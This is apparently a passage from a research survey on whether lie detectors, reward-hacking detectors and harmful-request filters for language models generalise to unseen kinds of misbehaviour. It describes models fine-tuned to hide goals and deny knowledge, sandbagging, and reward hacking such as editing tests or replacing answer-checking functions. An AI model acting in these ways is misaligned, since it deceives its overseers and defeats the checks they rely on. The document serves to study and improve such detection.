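| Dataset | The lie | Probe trained on other lies | Probe trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | The model follows an instruction to convince the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human | 0.76 | 1.00 |
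| Harm-pressure choice | The model picks a wrong answer to a question about a hazard when the context is harmful | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Gender secret | A model fine-tuned to know the user's gender denies knowing it | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | The model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question | 0.14 | 0.94 |

The last column serves as a generous ceiling control, because its probe reads the activations after a follow-up question. It shows that three of the four kinds of lie are easy to detect with labelled examples. Moving the first probe to a deeper layer raised its AUROC to 0.84 on the convincing game but lowered it to 0.31 on harm-pressure choice.

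An AUROC of 0.14 means that the probe ranked honest replies above lies most of the time. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents a false denial of hazardous knowledge in the opposite way to an ordinary fabrication. The wording of the replies could explain the result more simply. Al Zami and colleagues found that 125 of Llama-3.3-70B's 139 lies in this dataset deny knowledge, and that checking only whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916. A detector that treats denials as a sign of honesty would therefore score 1 − 0.916 = 0.084. The benchmark's own probe scored 0.12 on Llama, which could happen even if the model represents all lies in the same way.

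Judges fail on this dataset for a different reason, which is that a lie and an honest reply can have identical wording. On Llama, 78 lies and 112 honest replies consist only of the sentence "I do not know the answer." That sentence is a lie only if the model does know the answer, and the judge can't tell this from the reply.

Al Zami and colleagues tried to measure the model's knowledge directly. An AI assistant, Claude Opus, wrote 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could. The researchers put the same denials after all of them and took the difference between the two sets' average activations. This difference separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two models and narrowly on a third, but not on the fourth. With thresholds that flagged 1% of the honest replies in each dataset, none of the six detectors they compared caught more than 47% of the lies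 on any model.

### More access, more data and more kinds of lie

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained probes on one kind of lie from Liars' Bench while varying three resources an auditor might have: access to the model, training data and probe size. The probe's input was the text alone, the text and word probabilities, or both of these plus one or more hidden layers. It had between 100 and 3,000 training transcripts and between 1,200 and 30,000 parameters. In the training lies, the user asked whether a statement was true and a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) told the model to deceive. The unseen kinds were the convincing game and the two harm-pressure datasets, although only Llama had data for all three.

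With full access and the most data, the average AUROC was 0.99 on new statements with the training kind of lie and 0.67 on the unseen kinds. On Llama, AUROC was 0.18 lower for the convincing game than for the training kind of lie, and 0.49 lower for harm-pressure choice, where the probe performed at chance. The convincing game can also include an instruction to lie, so a probe that had learned to detect the effects of that instruction would do better there.

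| Extra resource | Training kind of lie | Unseen kinds |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | +0.13 | Helped on some kinds, hurt on harm-pressure choice |
| 3,000 transcripts instead of 100, with hidden layers | about +0.06 | −0.015 to −0.028 on average |
| A probe 25 times as large | +0.023 | +0.030 |

Each further hidden layer raised AUROC on the training kind by 0.01 or less. On harm-pressure choice, AUROC was highest when the probe used only the text and word probabilities. Goyal and colleagues suggest that hidden layers and extra data let a probe fit details specific to one kind of lie. The effect of adding data fits this explanation: AUROC on unseen kinds held steady up to about 560 transcripts and then declined, while AUROC on the training kind kept rising. The decline is small compared with the gap between 0.99 and 0.67, so using less data would not close that gap.

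Training on several kinds of lie has not made detectors work well on new kinds. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected lies in 12 settings. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models on half of the lie types to answer questions such as "Did you lie?" and tested them on the other half. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the training types but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, barely better than prompting a model without fine-tuning. Combining more datasets did not help. Moustafa and colleagues found that a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations was never the best training set. Both studies used few kinds of lie, however, so performance on new kinds might start to rise only after training on more kinds, as the pigeons' did.

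Detectors mostly transferred to new kinds of lie that were similar on the surface to the ones they were trained on. A detector trained on models falsely denying one ability also worked on models that deliberately played chess badly, another case of claimed inability. Training a detector on factual lies did not help it with role-play.

In the same study, the large model Qwen3-235B detected its own lies with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 using prompting alone. This result needs some caution because GPT-5 supplied the final labels, and one prompted language model may agree with another for reasons unrelated to lying. Some of the conversations also contained an explicit instruction to lie, which a detector could simply read.

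Judges also did better than probes in a lie-detection contest in July 2026. In EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective*, a competing team reports a mean AUROC of 0.926 for a method built on a small judge. All five linear probes the team tested did significantly worse than chance on at least one new dataset. But many of the lies were factual claims that the judge could check against facts it had learned in training, and the team had tuned its method by repeatedly submitting it for scoring on the same two validation sets.

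### Lies that come from training

Most of these lies follow from something in the prompt, but a model that acquired a hidden goal in training would lie without any such cue. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested detectors on both kinds of lie in *Did you lie?*, a paper from the AI Security Institute, a British government body.

For the prompted lies, 31 open-weight models answered trivia questions under 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying. For the trained lies, the researchers fine-tuned two Qwen models into 13 test models with seven types of hidden behaviour. Models of one type assumed that the user was female but denied knowing the user's gender. Models of another type made deliberate mistakes on maths questions in English. The detectors were trained on simpler lies, such as false statements about which country a city is in, so these behaviours were new to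 them. The table gives medians. Balanced accuracy gives lies and honest replies equal weight.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The activation probe still ranked the trained lies moderately well, but its threshold was in the wrong place, as with the bank's security alerts. The unrelated-questions classifier also lost most of its ability to rank them.

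The trained lies differ from the prompted ones in that the behaviour is new and the model has been fine-tuned. To separate these two effects, Cooney and colleagues put the instructions for the gender secret in the system prompt of an ordinary Qwen model. The activation probe (0.50) and the unrelated-questions classifier (0.51) still failed, so the new behaviour alone was enough to make them fail. The follow-up probe scored 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its lower score on the trained lies. This control covers only one behaviour in one model.

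The judge did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the choice of examples gave it an advantage. Cooney and colleagues kept only examples in which the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the truth, and the judge read that reasoning. On prompted lies from Llama-3.3-70B, which doesn't write out its reasoning first, the judge scored 0.53. It would also be less useful against a model that kept evidence of its lying out of its reasoning, which these models were not asked to do.

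### Whether the model believes otherwise

The researchers checked the reasoning because false statements from a fine-tuned model may not be lies. A model trained to say that the sky is green might believe it or produce the sentence by reflex. In either case, a detector that reports no lie is correct, but the test counts it as a miss. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open-weight test models and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. One family was trained to underperform on tests, and its developers wrote that the models probably did not think of themselves as underperforming.

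One way to look for a belief is to give the model a task where the belief matters but isn't mentioned. Asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, a model that believes the user is female should write "allée" instead of "allé". On such tasks, a model from Liars' Bench trained to believe the user was male acted on that belief 49% of the time. For the new test models, the figures were 60% and 78%, depending on the Qwen version. Even a model that fully held the belief would not reach 100%, because it could complete some of the tasks without using it.

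Prompted lies raise similar doubts. Smith and colleagues point out that a model playing a deceptive character may just be following instructions in a fiction, and that some prompts seem to change what the model believes. They also discuss a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice. They compare it to an opossum playing dead, because its behaviour misleads people but it probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything.

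Ordinary labelling errors add to the problem. Hopkins and colleagues changed about 25% of their labels after a check by GPT-5. Cooney and colleagues used a language model to check the answers treated as correct for Llama's replies in harm-pressure choice. The model disagreed with those answers for 34% of the replies labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. If the label were wrong in every such case, a perfect detector would have a balanced accuracy of only (66 + 87)/2 = 76.5%. Low scores on this dataset are therefore weaker evidence against a detector than low scores on the others.

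Better checking is circular, because researchers can prove that a model believes something it denies only by catching it lying with some other method. They can therefore build tests only from lies that at least one method already exposes, such as those the model admits in its reasoning. Lies that no known method exposes never enter the test set, so a high score is little evidence that a detector would catch them. Other evidence of belief includes the model's behaviour in unrelated situations, its activations and how developers trained it. Cooney and colleagues do not claim that any of these is sufficient alone.

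### One general detector or several targeted ones

Some researchers still consider a general lie detector a reasonable aim. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that safety tests can't be trusted without reliable detection of deception, and that methods using a model's internal representations are more promising. *Rift* (2026) offers some evidence that different lies share a signal. A probe trained on English lies had an AUROC of 1.0 on lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. But the models were small and lied only when instructed to, so the test didn't cover lies told for other reasons.

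Llama's results on Liars' Bench provide stronger support. Al Zami and colleagues excluded the denials of hazardous knowledge and obtained an average AUROC of about 0.92 with each of two methods. One was a probe trained on all the other datasets together. The other used no labelled lies, only the difference between the model's activations when it played honest and deceptive characters. Cooney and colleagues found that all four of their detectors worked better on more capable models, at least for prompted lies.

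The opposing view is that developers should name the kinds of deception they fear and build a detector for each. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes with different pairs of honest and deceptive instructions, including pairs for 16 types of deception such as bluffing, concealment and white lies. They tested the probes on ten datasets of replies from Gemma 2 9B.

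| Choice of probe | Mean AUROC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Generic instruction to be honest or deceptive | 0.689 | |
| One probe for all ten datasets, chosen on separate validation examples | 0.721 | +0.032 |
| The best targeted probe for each dataset, chosen from its test results | 0.797 | +0.108 |

The gain of 0.108 is an upper limit, because it depends on knowing the test results. In a fairer check, Natarajan and colleagues chose the best targeted probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. The chosen probe came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so chance doesn't fully explain the differences between probes. Choosing a probe this way still requires labelled examples of the new kind of lie.

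Their experiment most relevant to unseen lies needs only a description of the lie. They generated test scenarios for each of the 16 types and checked whether the probe with the matching name did best. The matching probe beat the generic probe on 12 types and ranked in the top three on eight, compared with about three expected by chance. Several probes worked well on many types, so part of their success comes from a signal shared by different kinds of deception.

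EleutherAI also favours running several narrow probes together. They take little compute, but their false alarms add up. If 16 probes each flag 1% of honest replies, and their errors are independent, together they flag 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%, of honest replies. To keep the total at 1%, each probe could flag only about 0.06%, which would make it miss more lies. Probes that flag the same honest replies add fewer false alarms, but they are also less likely to catch different lies.

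The evidence for a general detector would be much stronger if, with one threshold fixed in advance, its accuracy on held-out kinds of lie kept rising as researchers added training kinds. The test would have to include lies that models were trained to tell, and honest replies with the same wording as the lies. The evidence would favor targeted detectors if developers could choose a probe from a written description alone, and the chosen probes repeatedly caught more lies from new sources than a general probe did at the same total false-alarm rate.

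A targeted detector is already the better choice for a known behaviour with labelled examples. When Natarajan and colleagues trained probes on part of each dataset and tested them on the rest, AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Developers can't target a hidden goal that nobody has thought to describe, so they would need a detector that works on lies in general. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors might contribute to a wider audit but are far from supporting confident claims about what a model believes.

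## Detectors of reward hacking and harmful requests tested on new categories

Reward hacking means meeting the measured criterion without doing the task. For example, a language model asked to write a program that passes a set of tests might edit the tests instead. Reward hacking is often easier to label than a lie, because researchers can look for the edited file and don't have to establish what the model believes. Detectors of reward hacking still have to handle new categories, because models keep finding new ways to cheat. Filters for harmful requests do too, because users keep making new kinds of requests.

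### Reward hacking from eleven sources

Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, combined eleven public datasets with 92,761 entries and sorted the behaviour in them into six categories.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Output style gaming | The model fills a recommendation letter with superlatives because the score counts positive words |
| Sycophancy | The model agrees with the user's opinion whether or not it is correct |
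| Evaluation gaming | The model writes the expected answers into a program instead of computing them |
| Environment exploitation | The model changes a time limit so that a failing test passes |
| Reward tampering | The model replaces the function that checks its answer with one that always approves |
| Deception | The model reads the answer to a word game from a file, then invents plausible guesses |

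The main tests used 5,021 records from six of the sources. Each record contained a task and one response. Quan and colleagues gave these records to six general-purpose language models, with no extra training, and asked for the probability of reward hacking. Qwen 3.5 Flash had the best pooled AUROC, 0.962. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had a pooled AUROC of 0.960, but scored higher than Qwen when AUROC was averaged over the sources (0.951 against 0.943). GPT-5 Nano was the weakest, with a pooled AUROC of 0.817, and it flagged 35% of the clean responses.

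Two of the six sources, MALT and TRACE, contain long records of agents using tools over many steps. The table gives accuracy for the five models that covered every source.

| Model | Four other sources | MALT and TRACE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 96.1% | 80.2% | −15.9 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.9% | 82.5% | −13.4 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 88.3% | 76.2% | −12.1 points |
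| Llama 4 Maverick | 91.9% | 81.2% | −10.7 points |
| GPT-5 Nano | 73.6% | 83.0% | +9.4 points |

AUROC also fell for the four stronger models, so the threshold does not fully explain the drop. Quan and colleagues warn against attributing the drop to tool use, because the two groups of sources also differ in their tasks, length, mix of categories, and how researchers elicited and checked the behaviour.

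The scores by category narrow this down. All 407 deception records appear to come from MALT, where they make up all but 12 of the records tested. Qwen 3.5 Flash was right on 90.9% of them. To average 80.2% over both sources, it must have been right on only about 72% of the remaining records, nearly all of which are from TRACE. The same calculation gives between 65% and 75% for the other three strong models. Most of the drop therefore comes from TRACE, and long tool-use records are not always hard. (The test left out 153 MALT records because they were too long, so the very longest might be harder.)

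Categories and sources overlap elsewhere too. The four stronger models were right on 98% to 100% of reward-tampering records, but all of those records come from Countdown-Code, a dataset built around one arithmetic game. Reward tampering may be easy to spot in general, or only in this game.

### Holding out one source at a time

Quan and colleagues then fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to answer YES or NO when asked whether a record shows reward hacking. In each of six rotations, they left one source out of training and tested the model on it. The "after" column shows the average of three training runs.

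| Held-out source | Main behaviour | Same behaviour elsewhere in training? | AUROC before | AUROC after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown-Code | Reward tampering | No | 0.969 | 0.999 | +0.030 |
| MALT | Deception | No | 0.881 | 0.937 | +0.056 |
| TRACE | Evaluation gaming | Yes | 0.716 | 0.742 | +0.026 |
| Jozdien | Style and evaluation gaming | Yes | 0.745 | 0.984 | +0.239 |
| Matonski | Evaluation gaming | Yes | 0.977 | 0.982 | +0.005 |
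| School of Reward Hacks | Style and evaluation gaming | Yes | 0.869 | 0.729 | −0.140 |
| Average | | | 0.859 | 0.895 | +0.036 |

Fine-tuning helped on five sources and hurt on one, School of Reward Hacks. It helped in both rotations where the main behaviour was missing from training, while School of Reward Hacks contains behaviours that were still well represented in training. The drop is therefore hard to explain by an unseen category, and something else about the source must matter.

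One possible explanation is that the datasets differ in whether they pair hacking and clean responses. In School of Reward Hacks, nearly every task comes with both, so a detector can infer almost nothing about the label from the task alone. In Jozdien, which supplies more than half of the records left for that rotation, the responses are unpaired. A detector trained on Jozdien could therefore learn cues from the tasks that are useless on School of Reward Hacks. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully exclude stylistic cues unrelated to hacking. One could test for task cues by training a detector on some of Jozdien's tasks without the responses. If it scored well above 0.5 on the other Jozdien tasks, that would show the tasks contain such cues.

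The average gain of 0.036 is weak evidence that fine-tuning would help on a seventh source. Without Jozdien, the average change would be −0.005. If the six sources were a random sample and the rotations independent, the 95% interval for the average change would run from −0.09 to +0.16.

Fine-tuning also made the detector's probabilities worse. Negative log-likelihood is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the detector gave to the correct answer. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.69. After fine-tuning, the average score rose from 0.550 to 1.373, and on TRACE it rose from 0.822 to 3.707 even though AUROC improved slightly. The fine-tuned detector made some of its errors with great confidence. The Brier score, which averages the squared errors of the probabilities, also worsened slightly, from 0.180 to 0.190. On Matonski, AUROC rose but accuracy at a threshold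 of 0.5 fell from 93% to 83%.

In a follow-up, Quan and colleagues used reinforcement learning on the rotation that had failed. The model wrote its reasoning and then a probability p of hacking, and received a reward of 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 for hacking and 0 for clean. AUROC on School of Reward Hacks rose from 0.862 to 0.879. This avoided the large drop, but the gain was not statistically significant and came from a single training run.

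### A change of answer format

The benchmark also has a multiple-choice part, in which the detector judges a selected answer instead of a free-form response. Quan and colleagues trained on each part separately and tested on both.

| Training data | AUROC, open-ended | AUROC, multiple-choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.783 | 0.587 |
| Open-ended | 0.997 | 0.445 |
| Multiple-choice | 0.492 | 0.999 |

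Training on one format gave almost perfect scores on that format and removed whatever ability the model had on the other format. The 0.997 comes from a test in which all six open-ended sources were also in the training data. The average on held-out sources was 0.895, which suggests a gap of about 0.10, though the 0.997 is computed on all the sources pooled together and the 0.895 is an average of separate scores for each source.

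The two parts differ in format, but they also come from different datasets, and sycophancy appears only in the multiple-choice part. To isolate the effect of format, researchers could rewrite some open-ended records as multiple-choice questions and test the same detector on both versions.

### Whether transfer follows similarity

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer between three kinds of reward hacking: sycophancy in chat, padding in summaries (length bias), and cheating on programming tests (code gaming). A reward model scores responses during training so that a language model can learn to produce higher-scoring ones. One model, the Hacker, learned to find responses that the reward model overrates. A small classifier, the Auditor, learned to detect those responses from the reward model's activations.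 The table gives the Auditor's AUROC.

| Tested on | Auditor trained on the same kind | Auditors trained on another kind |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.82 | 0.75 (length bias), 0.62 (code gaming) |
| Length bias | 0.79 | 0.77 (sycophancy), 0.59 (code gaming) |
| Code gaming | 0.84 | 0.58 (sycophancy), 0.55 (length bias) |

The middle column serves as an upper bound. An Auditor trained on sycophancy scored only 0.02 lower on length bias than one trained on length bias itself, while one trained on code gaming scored 0.20 lower. Auditors transferred poorly between code gaming and the other two categories in either direction, scoring 0.55 to 0.62.

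Beigi and colleagues attribute this to how similar the kinds of hacking are. On their two-dimensional map of the reward model's activations, sycophancy and length bias nearly overlapped, while code gaming formed a separate cluster. The explanation is plausible, but the Auditor takes those same activations as input, so the map and the Auditor's results are not independent evidence. Three kinds of hacking also give only three pairs to compare. And code gaming involves programs while the other two involve ordinary prose, so the Auditor may have failed to transfer between types of text rather than types of cheating. Testing it on padded programs would help to distinguish these possibilities.

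The hacking itself spread differently. Training the Hacker on code gaming raised its rate of sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, while training it on length bias raised the rate only to 41.8%. Yet an Auditor trained on code gaming was worse at detecting sycophancy than one trained on length bias. A developer who catches a model cheating on code and trains a detector on those examples could therefore miss other kinds of hacking the model learned at the same time.

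Similarity is a useful guide to transfer only if it measures what the detector relies on. In the RH-Detect rotations, detectors transferred well in one direction between two datasets with the same category names, but badly in the other. Lie detectors transferred mostly between lies that looked alike on the surface.

### A filter that seems to transfer

Filters for harmful requests have produced some of the worst and best results on new data. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes with over 98% accuracy on familiar data lost 15 to 99 percentage points on other datasets. By contrast, *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) reports that its filter, LEG, did about as well on three of four unseen topics as on familiar ones.

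LEG is a small model that labels a request safe or unsafe and marks the words that explain the decision. Islam and Surdeanu trained one version on all of WildGuardMix, a dataset of safe and unsafe requests, and another on the same dataset with four randomly chosen risk topics removed. *WildGuard* (2024), the paper that introduced the dataset, gives the number of harmful requests on each topic in the test set. The last two columns below are calculated from those numbers and the F1 scores.

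| Removed topic | F1, topic in training | F1, topic removed | Caught, topic in training | Caught, topic removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 | 24 of 31 | 14 of 31 |
| False or misleading information | 98.9 | 98.9 | 43 of 44 | 43 of 44 |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 | 49 of 60 | 48 of 60 |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 | 39 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

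All eight F1 scores match these whole numbers if each topic's test contained only harmful requests. Precision would then always be 100%, and a filter that flagged everything would score 100. The results therefore measure how many harmful requests LEG caught, but not whether the second version flagged more harmless ones.

On the last three topics together, both versions caught 131 of 144 requests. Islam and Surdeanu conclude that LEG has learned general signs of unsafe behaviour instead of words tied to one topic. This may be right, but the training data still included topics closely related to some of the removed ones. For instance, they removed "false or misleading information" but kept "causing material harm by disseminating misinformation". Copyright, the only topic on which LEG did much worse, had no obvious related topic in the training data.

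The harmless examples may also have contributed to the drop on copyright. WildGuardMix includes safe questions about copyright, such as whether someone may write a sequel to a favourite book for a class. If these stayed in the training data after the harmful copyright requests were removed, LEG could have learned that questions about copyright are safe. The bank's detector made the same mistake with job offers when it trained on only honest ones.

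The topics also share a method of production, since GPT-4 wrote many of the harmful requests in WildGuardMix from a fixed instruction with a different topic inserted each time. A filter could learn the style of those requests and recognise it in a topic it wasn't trained on. When the 86-million-parameter version of LEG was trained on one of three datasets and tested on another, it scored between 1 and 20 F1 points lower than a version trained on the test dataset's own training data. The datasets differ in topics, sources and labelling rules, so these losses don't isolate the effect of style.

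### Recognising a risk outside the list

Some filters are language models that receive a list of forbidden categories with each request, so the operator can add a category without retraining. Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RSafe*, tested this on requests from WildGuardMix, a dataset their filter had not trained on. F1 was 0.772 with the filter's usual list and 0.823 with the dataset's own categories. They note that this helps only if the operator can name the new category.

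In *ProGuard*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to remove that requirement. Their filter must detect when an unsafe request or image fits none of the listed categories, and suggest a name for the missing one. They trained it by reinforcement learning on about 87,000 examples of text, images, or both, randomly deleting categories from the list. For the test, they deleted half the categories in each benchmark's list. The table gives F1 for detecting that a risk was outside the list.

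| Benchmark | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | ProGuard-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis2.0 | 31.8 | 35.7 | 63.6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 27.5 | 33.9 | 67.9 |
| ProGuard, text | 17.1 | 31.7 | 56.9 |
| BeaverTails-V | 43.2 | 51.1 | 63.1 |
| ProGuard, text and image | 30.4 | 43.0 | 60.3 |
| LlavaGuard | 19.4 | 57.1 | 66.9 |
| ProGuard, image | 15.0 | 48.4 | 57.6 |

ProGuard-7B did best on every benchmark. The two general-purpose models tended to force unfamiliar risks into one of the remaining categories. Yu and colleagues describe the task as still highly challenging, and comparison with a simple baseline supports this. If a share q of the examples lies outside the list, a program that always answers "outside" has an F1 of 2q/(1 + q). With q = 0.5, that is 66.7%, which is higher than ProGuard-7B's score on five of the seven benchmarks. The right baseline may be higher or lower, because deleting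 half the categories doesn't necessarily put half the examples outside the list. Reporting precision and recall separately would make the scores easier to interpret.

Naming the missing category was even harder. Yu and colleagues scored each suggested name from 0 to 100 by its similarity to the true name and its synonyms. ProGuard-7B's average scores ranged from 6 to 33, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 4 to 36. On LlavaGuard, ProGuard-7B had one of its best scores for recognising risks outside the given categories but its worst for naming them.

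The training data still included the categories deleted from the list. For example, ProGuard might have trained on many examples of fraud, some with "fraud" on the list and some without. Aegis2.0, BeaverTails-V and LlavaGuard also supplied some of its training data. The test therefore measures whether the filter can compare a risk with the list it receives, which is useful when policies change, but it does not test unseen categories in the sense that the other experiments do.

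### Why the outcomes differ

The designs differ in what the researchers removed and in what counts as a correct answer.

| Experiment | Removed | Correct answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RH-Detect | One source from training | "Reward hacking" | AUROC rose on five sources and fell on one |
| Adversarial Reward Auditing | Two of three kinds of hacking from training | "Exploitative" | AUROC of 0.55 to 0.77 on the missing kinds |
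| LEG | Four risk topics from training | "Unsafe" | Little change on three topics, large drop on one |
| ProGuard | Half the categories from the list | "Outside the list" | F1 of 57 to 68 |

Much of the contrast between LEG and ProGuard may come from the different answers they have to give. If a fraud request resembles the cyberattack requests in training, LEG benefits because "unsafe" is correct for both. But when fraud is missing from ProGuard's list and cyberattacks are still on it, the resemblance hurts ProGuard, because it may choose "cyberattack" when the correct answer is "outside".

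The breadth of the removed category probably matters too. LEG still trained on ten other topics of harmful request, whereas Fomin's probe did much worse on harmful requests when its training data contained none. The Auditor trained on only one kind of hacking, so it had little chance to learn what several kinds have in common.

LEG also had the advantage of training and testing on the same dataset, while each RH-Detect rotation changed the authors, the tasks and usually the model that wrote the responses. Researchers could measure this advantage by removing fraud from LEG's training data, along with the harmless questions about money and contracts that resemble it. They would then compare this version with one trained on fraud, testing both on fraudulent and harmless requests from WildGuardMix and from a second dataset. If the two did equally well on WildGuardMix but the version trained without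 fraud did worse on the second dataset, much of LEG's apparent transfer would come from the way WildGuardMix was made.
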